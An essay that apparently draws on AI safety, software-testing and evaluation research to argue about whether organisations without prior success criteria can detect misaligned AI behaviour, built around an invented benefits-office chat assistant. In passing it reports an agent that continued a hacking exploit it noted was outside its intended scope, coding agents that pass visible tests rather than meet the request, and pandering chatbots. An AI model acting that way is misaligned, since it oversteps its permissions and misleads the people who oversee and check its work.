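# Undefined success criteria and the detection of misaligned behaviour in AI deployments

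## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Organisations often put an AI system into use with no stated purpose beyond to "raise productivity" or "modernise", and before anyone has written down what result would count as success. This habit is criticised for wasting money. A more serious criticism is that such an organisation cannot detect misalignment, because nobody there is able to notice if the system's behaviour departs from what the organisation wanted. This claim draws on ideas from AI safety research, software testing and the evaluation of public programmes. These fields use some of the same words in different ways, so this section first defines the terms, using an invented example.

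### A benefits office and its assistant

A public office pays housing support to people on low incomes, who used to phone or queue at a counter. The office launches a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about the rules and help people fill in the claim form. It announces the purpose as "to improve service", and no other document adds detail. The head of the office wants shorter queues, caseworkers want complete claims, and the finance director wants to pay for fewer hours on the phones, but nobody asks them to choose between these aims.

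By autumn the supplier's dashboard shows good figures for the number of conversations, the share that end without a handover to staff, and user ratings. But when someone describes a complicated situation, such as irregular earnings or a shared tenancy, the assistant replies briefly and politely that claims of this kind often fail, and links to the rules. The reply is true, but many of the people who receive it are entitled to the money, and they thank the assistant, close the window and never claim it.

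*Deployment* means putting an AI system into real use, including in pilots with real users or real cases. *Intent* is what the people responsible for a deployment want it to achieve, whether or not they have written it down. The office therefore has an intent, or several that overlap, since none of its managers wanted entitled people to go without support. *Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour of a deployed system that departs from intent, whatever the cause.

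The assistant's habit is a *purpose divergence*, meaning misaligned behaviour that breaks no rule but fails to achieve, or works against, the deployment's purpose. If the assistant had shown one claimant another's bank details, that would have been a *boundary violation*, meaning misaligned behaviour that breaks a law, a permission or a norm almost any deployer would hold. Somebody would have complained within the day, and the office would have taken the complaint seriously without needing a definition of good service. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a real boundary violation, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and argued for continuing anyway.

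The office lacks an *outcome criterion*, a statement of a result that matters, how someone will measure it and what value counts as acceptable. The office could write, "Among people whose chats describe a situation that entitles them to support, the share who file a complete claim within a month should be no lower than it was when people dealt with staff. We will check this by matching a sample of chats to case files." The old figure for staff is the *baseline*, the value of a measure before the deployment or without it. The *threshold* is the value at which the verdict or the decision changes. Here the threshold equals the baseline, but a more ambitious office could require an improvement. A *prior criterion* is one the office sets before it sees any results from the assistant.

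Instead, the office has *proxy metrics*, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. "Service" is a *construct*, something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The *construct validity* of a measure is how well it captures the construct people take it to stand for. A star rating may have fair validity as a measure of courtesy but almost none as a measure of whether people receive the benefits they are entitled to. *Statement 12*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, requires government agencies to define success criteria for AI systems. It lists value metrics, such as social outcomes, separately from adoption metrics, such as frequency of use and user sentiment, and from counts of how often a human had to step in. The benefits office has adoption metrics and intervention counts but no value metrics.

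### The argument, premise by premise

The charge against the office, and against every organisation like it, rests on four premises.

1. Misalignment is departure from intent.
2. Detecting a departure requires a reference to compare the behaviour against.
3. Without prior criteria, the organisation has no usable reference.
4. Whatever the organisation measures instead does not reveal the departure.

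Therefore the departure goes undetected.

Premise 1 follows common usage. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, gives a definition that covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice much research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) specifies that the relevant intentions are those of "developers and/or deployers". In the benefits office, the deployer's intent is the relevant one, and the developer of the underlying model may know nothing about housing support.

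Misalignment, defined this way, can come from a model's own unwanted tendencies or from deployers who set a sound model to work towards the wrong measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. A pandering assistant might assure people of money they will not get. In the second case, if the supplier configures the assistant to keep handovers low, a model that follows instructions well will do so at the claimants' expense. Something similar happened at Starbucks in South Korea, where someone reportedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan on a tumbler. The phrase it supplied met the request but caused public offence. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without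 opening the attachments.

Misalignment in the broad sense includes the sound model given the wrong measure, though some readers will call that mismanagement. The remedies do differ, since retraining the model doesn't fix a badly chosen target. But the claimant loses the same money whether the model or the target is at fault, and the office has the same difficulty finding out. OpenAI also uses the broad sense on its alignment blog, where it treats a model's failure to benefit its users as something to look for under the heading of misalignment, and judges it by how users react. The broad sense has a limit, because it depends on intent and not on harm. If an office secretly wanted fewer people to claim, an assistant that drove them away would be aligned with that office's intent, however bad the result.

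Großmann points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, people can easily pick whichever meaning makes the result "unintended". Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Suppose the assistant shortened the queues but also sent caseworkers more incomplete forms. The head of the office could call that the improvement everyone had meant, while the caseworkers could call it the opposite. This difficulty supports premise 3, because an intent that shifts with the result is a poor standard for judging behaviour. It also threatens the conclusion, because if the intent was never settled, there may be no departure from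 it to miss.

Software testers have worked on premise 2 for decades as the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of a program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a partial function *D* that maps a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false, but returns nothing for some sequences. The paper also defines a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if every sequence *a* that it accepts is acceptable, *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, and complete if it accepts every acceptable sequence, *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*.

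The notation helps to separate premise 3 from premise 4. Premise 3 concerns silence, meaning that the office has no test that gives any answer on whether entitled people are claiming. Premise 4 concerns unsoundness. Once the office treats ratings as its test, it accepts the conversation in which an entitled person said thank you and gave up.

Without a reference, people may still notice that something has changed, but they have trouble saying what the change means. Zeller (2003) wrote in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* that in the absence of a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", and programmers must then decide whether they want the surprise. A caseworker, for example, might see that claims from people with irregular earnings have dropped. The drop would look the same whether entitled people were giving up or people had stopped filing hopeless claims, which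 the finance director would count as a success.

Much of the dispute is about what "usable" means in premise 3. A reference need not be a document. Barr and colleagues describe *implicit* oracles, which rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault, and need no specification. When no automatic check exists, a human tester falls back on informal expectations and norms. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the test of a program or acts as the judge, and finds that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. Such a verdict is harder to defend when somebody challenges it. In programme evaluation, a method called goal-free evaluation deliberately keeps the evaluator unaware of the stated goals.

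These substitutes miss some faults, and premise 3 is most plausible for the faults they miss. Implicit oracles find only "limited categories of bugs", according to *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023); they resemble the office's ability to recognise a leak of bank details. Mughal and Bilal point out that a test that takes a program's current behaviour as its standard will catch later changes but miss a fault that was there from the start. An office that compared this month's chats with last month's would likewise miss the assistant's habit, which was there on the day of the launch. Systems built on language models add another complication, because their correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued" (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026), meaning that the same question can have many acceptable answers. A supervisor who reads any one of the assistant's discouraging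 replies will probably find it acceptable, since the damage shows up across hundreds of them.

Premise 4 is a claim about what happens in practice, so it has to be supported by cases. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that explicit constructs give an evaluation "a stable reference point". Without them, they expect evaluators to credit the model with effects that come from workflow or incentives, to rely on brittle proxies that drift away from what they are meant to measure, and to base decisions on metrics that don't reliably track what happens to people. AI systems that work towards passing a check can make the drift worse. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had a complete reference program to reproduce and, in 12 of 18 runs, could also see which of a set of tests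 they were passing. The agents, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "deliver what you check, not what you requested".

A substitute measure may still reveal misaligned behaviour. If the benefits office had tracked claims by household type for its budget, the drop would have been visible. Written criteria can also specify the wrong thing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns of this in automated code review: "If the specification is wrong, the pipeline confirms the wrong thing".

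### Three versions of the claim

The claim that an organisation without success criteria "cannot detect misalignment" has three possible meanings, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The *logical* version holds that nobody can identify a departure without some reference. It relies on premise 2, with premise 1 supplying the definition. No survey of company rollouts could refute it, because it concerns what the word "departure" means. It is also modest, since the reference need not be written down, exist before the launch or belong to the organisation. A caseworker's private idea of a decent service would be enough.

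On the *practical* version, organisations without written prior criteria usually miss purpose divergence or find it late. This version does not cover boundary violations. It depends most on premise 4, that the substitute measures fail to reveal the problem, and needs only a weaker form of premise 3, that the unwritten references are too vague or too scattered to be reliable. "Usually" makes this a claim about frequency and implies a comparison with organisations that have written criteria. If those organisations miss purpose divergence just as often, the lack of written criteria does not explain the failures. "Late" also needs a definition. For the benefits office, a sensible test would be whether the managers learn of the problem before they renew the contract, or before claimants lose money that the office cannot pay back.

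On the *universal* version, these organisations can detect no misaligned behaviour at all. This requires premise 3 to hold in its strictest reading, under which norms, laws, complaints and common sense are not usable references. It also requires premise 4 to hold without exception, for leaked bank details and discouraged claimants alike. One organisation that caught its system misbehaving without having written any criteria would refute this version.

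It is easy to slide from the logical version to the universal one because "reference" can change meaning between premises. In premise 2 it covers any standard, which is why the premise looks undeniable, but in premise 3 it tends to mean only a dated, written criterion. Narrowing the word this way assumes the point in dispute, that only a prior criterion can serve as a reference.

### What the claim does not say

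The claim differs from the common complaint that AI projects fail commercially. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes a pattern of "demo success, production failure", in which an impressive prototype proves impractical to run because of its data needs, its response times or the law. An organisation generally notices when a tool does not work or cannot be kept running. The benefits office's tool, by contrast, runs smoothly and people like it. A more effective system can even be less aligned. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports this result for groups of AI agents working on consulting and software problems, with some models but not all. The claim and the complaint overlap where the purpose was profit. A loss is then evidence of purpose divergence, though it may equally come from an expensive contract rather than the system's behaviour.

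The claim also does not mean that the model does badly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the prompts, tools and interface around it, and *C* the users, the task and the oversight. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The clinics get different behaviour from the same *M*, so no test of *M* alone can detect the difference. They also audited eleven benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

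Tests of prediction have a similar gap. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) observes that enterprises still evaluate AI largely on forecasting and ranking accuracy, which does not cover the consequences of acting on a forecast. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a model may improve quickly at coding or mathematics, where success is easy to measure, while staying unreliable in tasks that call for social judgement. The benefits assistant could score full marks in an examination on the housing rules, and its statement that claims from people with irregular earnings often fail would be marked correct.

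## What has to be in place before a divergence can be detected

A caseworker's private idea of decent service can serve as a reference, but somebody still has to compare the assistant's behaviour with it, notice a difference, judge the difference too large and act on it. Detection in this sense is a comparison with five parts: a named outcome, an observable that tracks the outcome, a baseline or comparison group, a threshold, and someone obliged to act on the result.

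The criterion the benefits office could have written has the first four parts, but it leaves out who must act if fewer entitled people claim.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without a named outcome, people collect data and don't know what to look for in it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint from three workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. The benefits office's logs would show the length, tone, topic and hour of every chat, but the goal "to improve service" gives an analyst no reason to examine one of these before another.

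A divergence is hard to detect when nobody can see the outcome. Labels saying whether a deployed system was right are often late, expensive or never available, according to research that Rao and colleagues reviewed. In the benefits office, someone who is entitled to benefits but gives up leaves no case file, so an analyst who starts from the files will never find them. The US Social Security Administration had a similar gap in its phone metrics, which its inspector general examined in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Fox News reported from the audit that about 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service because callers hung up, missed the callback or got a busy signal. The agency's wait-time metrics left those calls out. Its average speed of answer for June was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold instead of asking for a callback waited 64.5 minutes,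 according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

A baseline shows what difference the system made. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend comparing a decision system with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what the organisation would do without it, usually applying manual rules and staff discretion. The figure from before the launch is an easy substitute but can mislead. In 2017, New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and pretrial detention then fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often arrive alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall the tool caused. A comparison group helps separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms. In a six-year randomised trial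 at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and a reform that affected all students equally could not have produced that difference between the groups.

Participants in the NIST workshops also asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Without a threshold, nobody has a reason to investigate when a figure is slightly higher or lower than the last one. Participants were also unsure what should happen after an alarm. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These remarks show that practitioners recognise all five gaps, but not how common the gaps are, because Rao and colleagues sorted statements by theme and did not survey organisations.

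NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a voluntary framework now under revision, asks organisations to assign responsibility for switching off systems whose outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also asks them to determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether its deployment should proceed. Both steps rely on an earlier one, documenting the intended purposes. An organisation that skips this step has to reconstruct the purposes when it makes the decision, with the contract up for renewal and several people having a stake in the answer.

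### Two worlds with the same dashboard

Suppose the supplier's dashboard shows that 82% of the assistant's 10,000 weekly conversations close without a human stepping in. That figure would be the same whether the assistant answered 95% of those closed conversations correctly or only 70%, with the users who didn't get a correct answer giving up.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 8,200 | 8,200 |
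| Answered correctly | 7,790 | 5,740 |
| Gave up | 410 | 2,460 |
| Correct answers expected in an audit of 400 | 380 | 280 |
| Standard error of the audit, in percentage points | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The dashboard looks the same in both worlds because it counts people who gave up the same way as people who were satisfied. Suppliers do count this way. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from the customer-service AI company Intercom, distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread by the customer bosbeest, Intercom confirmed that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. A later reply from staff doesn't by itself change that.

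A random audit can distinguish world A from world B. The office draws 400 closed conversations at random, and an experienced caseworker judges whether each person left with the right answer for their circumstances. If the true share of correct answers is *p* and the sample size is *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The share of correct answers in the sample will therefore nearly always be between 93% and 97% in world A, and between 65% and 75% in world B. At six minutes a conversation, the audit takes only 40 hours.

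The audit can tell the worlds apart without a baseline or a threshold, but only if the marking instructions name an outcome. A caseworker who checked only whether the assistant's statements were true would pass its discouraging replies, and world B would then look much like world A.

### How a threshold turns an estimate into a verdict

The two worlds are far apart, and a real office may face a closer call. Let the true rate be 88%, and let the office require 90%. If an audit of 400 conversations finds 88%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 91%. It includes the required rate, so the office has no verdict. If an audit of 1,600 finds 88%, the interval runs from about 86.4% to 89.6%, and the assistant has failed. (A sample that large is best spread over several weeks. Taken from a single week's 8,200 closed conversations, it would give a slightly narrower interval.)

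The office also needs the required rate to decide how much auditing to pay for. A finding of 88% rules out 90% once the sample passes roughly 1,000 conversations, so the 600 beyond that only add a margin of safety. If the office had required 80%, the first 400 would have been plenty.

Without a required rate, neither audit can show whether performance is acceptable. The larger one gives a more precise estimate, but people can still interpret it as they like. The supplier can say that nearly nine in ten closed conversations ended with a correct answer, and a tenants' group can say that almost a thousand people a week did not get one.

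Some failures can be detected even without an agreed threshold. If the managers have not agreed on a number but would each set it somewhere between 80% and 95%, they will all reject the 70% of world B. The missing number matters only when the result falls inside the range that people would defend. Liu and colleagues cite an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital system. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Few doctors would need a written threshold to find that miss rate alarming. Whether the alert rate is tolerable depends on how many alerts the staff have time to answer.

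### What more data cannot settle

Larger samples don't settle an undecided threshold, and they don't settle an undecided purpose either. Suppose two possible intents disagree on whether the same behaviour is a success. Even a complete record of what the assistant did and what followed would leave that disagreement in place, so no amount of data about the behaviour can show which one was intended. The office in world B could read all 8,200 closed conversations and still not know whether it had wanted fewer phone calls given that trade-off.

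Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give reasons to doubt that a deployer's intent can be inferred from conduct, such as the head of the office renewing the assistant's contract every year. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions well or badly. The person's behaviour is then π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, some planner satisfies the equation, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward will always fit.

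Preferring simple explanations is not enough to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Someone who pursues *R* sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst means to it, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the two descriptions are about equally complex. The head's renewals fit a manager who wants short queues and judges the assistant well, but also one who wants complete claims and judges it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that statements about what is cannot establish what ought to be without further assumptions.

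People add such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about whose behaviour is irrational, and conclude that they must share assumptions that do not come from the behaviour itself. The head's colleagues therefore know a good deal about what she wants, and they can ask her. The result rules out inferring an intent from conduct alone, but not learning it through conversation.

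### Recovering an intent that nobody wrote down

Premise 2 is that detection requires a reference. Premise 3, that an organisation without prior criteria has no usable reference, does not follow if staff can share an intent without writing it down.

Contract law depends on people being able to recognise when someone has broken a term that was never written down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her way, she walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that her employer, a court and her neighbours would all read the contract as forbidding her to break things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to build AI systems that can find such implied terms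 for themselves. Detecting the divergence doesn't require that ability in the robot, since anyone who sees the broken vase knows that the robot has departed from what its owner wanted.

They also argue that nobody can write a complete contract. The parties fail to foresee some events, find others too expensive to describe, and leave out terms that no court could check. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later. The benefits office's criterion would also be incomplete. If the assistant met its target for claims but began recommending a moneylender to people waiting for payment, the managers would object for reasons they had not written down. An organisation with prior criteria still relies on unwritten ones, so it differs only in degree from an organisation that has none.

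Unwritten intent can also be investigated, and Holmes and colleagues set out a procedure that uses interviews, workshops, surveys and existing documents. They write that a language model can summarise the documents, but that learning about incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure typically requires talking to the people concerned. Their example is a publicly owned railway that plans to use AI to screen job applicants. They turn the worry that the tool creates rework for staff into a construct called productivity, and the worry that it shifts liability onto frontline workers into one called accountability. Because this is a worked example rather than a trial, it shows how such an inquiry would go but not how often one succeeds.

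In the benefits office, the inquiry could take an afternoon. An auditor tells the head, two caseworkers and the finance director about a woman with irregular earnings who is entitled to support, reads the assistant's reply, thanks it and never claims. If the auditor asked whether they wanted that outcome, all of them would say no. The office would then have a usable reference even though it never wrote a criterion, which is enough to refute premise 3 as a general statement.

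The example depends on somebody having found the woman's case and thought to ask about it. It also gives the office an outcome but no threshold. Implied terms are most reliable where almost everyone would condemn the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show this by changing their own story. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and the worker cannot move them in time without breaking the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. There is then no easy answer. Shared norms therefore help most with boundary violations and much less with a purpose divergence that consists of a bad trade, such as cutting ten minutes from the queue but discouraging some number of claimants.

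### When the deployer wants several things at once

People in the benefits office disagree about trade-offs of this kind, between queues, complete claims and phone hours. An auditor who asks the head, the caseworkers and the finance director what they intend will get three different answers, and still won't know which one is the office's intent.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two conditions that look alike from outside. Under *normative uncertainty*, more information will help establish what the people concerned want. Under *normative indeterminacy*, there is nothing yet to learn, because no prior standard or consensus exists. They criticise treating the second condition as the first, for example by observing people's choices in the hope that one underlying set of preferences will emerge.

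Even when everyone knows what each manager wants, a vote among the managers can fail to settle what the system should do. Suppose the supplier offers three settings: brief replies, step-by-step help with the form, or an email from a caseworker the next day. The head, thinking of the queue, ranks them in that order. The caseworkers prefer step-by-step help, then the email, then brief replies. The finance director prefers the email, then brief replies, then step-by-step help, which prompts the most phone calls. Brief replies beat step-by-step help by two votes to one, step-by-step help beats the email by two to one, and the email beats brief replies by two to one, so no setting wins overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economics of such problems to argue that people's separate assessments of their own welfare do not add up to one coherent standard unless the group makes a collective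 judgment about which values to pursue, and that any such judgment will leave the result misaligned with somebody's values.

Housing agencies have long worked with rules that serve more than one aim. Liu and colleagues cite a study of how agencies in the United States decide who gets housing vouchers first. The priority categories mixed ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local residents and a concern for health, and these aims sometimes competed. An agency with such rules cannot say that a new scoring system has departed from their intent, because the rules never had a single intent.

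Conflicting intents complicate the claim under examination. If someone with authority has ranked the managers' aims, the office can judge the assistant's behaviour against that ranking, even if it is unwritten. If nobody has, there is no fact about whether the assistant departed from the office's intent on the behaviour that divides the managers, so there is no departure for the office to miss. The office can still detect departures from each manager's intent. An audit could report that phone hours fell, as the finance director hoped, and that complete claims also fell, against the caseworkers' wishes. The office can also judge a result that all the managers condemn, as they would the woman's case.

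When people disagree about what a system should achieve, writing down a criterion in advance settles the dispute against some of them, whereas critics usually treat it as recording an intent that already existed. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to ask early who takes part in that decision and which variables will measure the outcome. They would resolve in advance only the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and leave the others for the people affected to judge as they arise. They also value dissent as a source of information, since an objection from outside the usual channels can show that the agreed standard is itself in question. For example, a caseworker might complain that the satisfaction survey never reaches people who gave up. The proposal is conceptual, and involving more people makes it harder to arrive at a criterion that anyone can apply.

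### Three ways to miss a divergence

An organisation can fail to catch misaligned behaviour at three different points, and each failure has its own remedy.

Sometimes nobody observes the behaviour. This happens in World B as long as the office looks only at the dashboard, and it happened with the Social Security calls that the wait-time metrics left out. The observable is missing in these cases, and can be supplied by, for instance, auditing a random sample. Prior criteria help indirectly, by giving someone a reason to look in the right place.

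In other cases people observe the behaviour but do not recognise it as a departure, because they lack a named outcome, a baseline or a threshold to judge it against. KFF Health News reported that Social Security's phone bot was handling nearly 41% of calls, according to the agency, while the agency's Facebook page collected occasional complaints that the bot was uncooperative. Without knowing what share of callers the bot should be able to help, or how many callers staff had helped before, a reader could see either a success with a few complaints or a failure that most callers did not report. Prior criteria most directly remedy this kind of failure, and the practical version of the claim is most likely to be right here.

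The last failure occurs when somebody recognises the departure but the decision stays the same, as happened with AI medical note-taking tools in Ontario. More measurement won't help, because either nobody in the organisation has both the duty and the power to act, or the person who does has reasons not to. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned reasons such as competitive pressure and weak incentives to report incidents. A written criterion may make inaction more embarrassing, but it doesn't compel anyone to act unless it specifies who must act and by when.

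Telling these failures apart in a real case requires deciding who counts as the organisation. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office notices that people with irregular earnings have stopped claiming, understands why, and mentions it only to a colleague. The caseworker has detected the divergence, but the office has missed it by the test proposed earlier, which is whether the managers learn of the problem before they renew the contract. Suppose instead that the caseworker sends a memo to the head of the office, who reads it, agrees with it, and renews the contract anyway to keep the queue down. In that case the office detected the divergence and then made a bad decision. Cases of this second kind are common in complaints about AI deployments, but they are not evidence that an organisation without criteria cannot see what its system is doing.

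## Whether criteria must be set before deployment

The auditor who works out in an afternoon what the benefits office intended is talking to managers who already have some idea of how the assistant is doing. Their answers don't satisfy Premise 3, which requires criteria set before deployment. Whether the timing matters is partly an empirical question. The best evidence comes from medicine, where for decades researchers could run trials without declaring in advance which result would count as success.

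### Heart trials before and after registration

In a *preregistered* trial, researchers record the outcomes they will measure in a public, dated register before they have results. The entry names a primary outcome, which is the main one used to judge whether the trial succeeded. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from those registered, usually without telling the reader.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from before and after registration became compulsory. All 55 trials had funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials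 before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the Institute became more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials more often compared treatments with existing drugs, and found that about the same share used a placebo in both periods. But they say their design cannot establish a cause.

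They also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. This finding doesn't depend on comparing decades. Researchers who were free to choose their main outcome afterwards could have presented nearly half of these trials as successes, which is not far below the old rate. Some of those 12 benefits may be real, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 17 earlier successes came from choosing the outcome afterwards.

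Registering an outcome doesn't guarantee that researchers will report it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The trial researchers failed to report 23 of the 97 primary outcomes they had declared as primary outcomes, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

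These were prominent trials in journals that had endorsed rules against the practice, and the evidence was often on a public web page. An AI deployment rarely gets that much scrutiny. If the benefits office wrote a criterion, filed it and reported something else a year later, probably nobody would compare the two.

### Twenty measures and at least one success

Choosing the measure after seeing the data makes a false finding of success more likely, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the office's assistant changes nothing, and the office tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% probability of showing an improvement by chance. The probability that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the office has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement. If it had named a single measure beforehand, the chance would have been 5%.

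The measures on a real dashboard tend to move together, so the true figure would lie between 5% and 64%. Collecting more data doesn't lower it, because a test with a 5% error rate errs 5% of the time whatever the sample size. But a larger sample does make accidental improvements smaller, so requiring a minimum improvement helps, which is another reason to have a threshold.

There are several respectable ways to avoid accepting a disappointing result. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists common ones, including leaving the result unpublished, searching for a subgroup that benefited and predicting that the effects will appear later. It treats these as rational responses to researchers' incentives and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be saying that the assistant works well for pensioners, or that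 the gains will come next year.

Critics of a deployment can make the same mistake. If a tenants' group searched 20 types of household for a fall in claims, it would have the same 64% chance of finding one even if the system had harmed nobody. A caseworker who happens to notice a drop among people with irregular earnings therefore has grounds for suspicion, but needs a new month of data to confirm it.

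Another problem, besides luck, is that several correct figures can describe the same facts. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a hypothetical example in a note on how AI changes the way people divide their time (METR, 2026). A software engineer has an eight-hour day to spend on documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. The engineer splits the day evenly between them and completes four documents and 0.8 of a code change. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer, still dividing the day evenly, completes four of each.

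The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. METR also calculates a 124% gain in value, assuming that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. If the engineer's employer had promised its board to double productivity, it would have missed that target by the first calculation and met it by the other two. Anyone choosing a calculation afterwards would already know which ones met the target.

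Something similar happens in real firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, work was held up at code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A manager who counted coding activity would therefore report a larger gain than one who counted finished software.

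### Why impressions are a poor substitute

An organisation without a preset measure can ask users whether the tool helps, as government trials of AI office assistants have done by asking about time saved. A METR experiment shows how inaccurate such answers can be (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

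In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three. The researchers criticise earlier field studies for counting lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity. They instead measured the proportional change in expected completion time when AI was allowed, compared with when it was not.

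Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a description of the study, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The completion times were also self-reported, since the programmers logged their hours on each task. They could therefore say how long a job had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise. An organisation asks staff to make the same comparison when it asks whether a tool saves time, which requires them to estimate a baseline they never observed.

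The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, and METR no longer treats it as current. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR distrusts the results. For the ten programmers who returned from the first study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimate was a 4% cut, and that interval also included zero.

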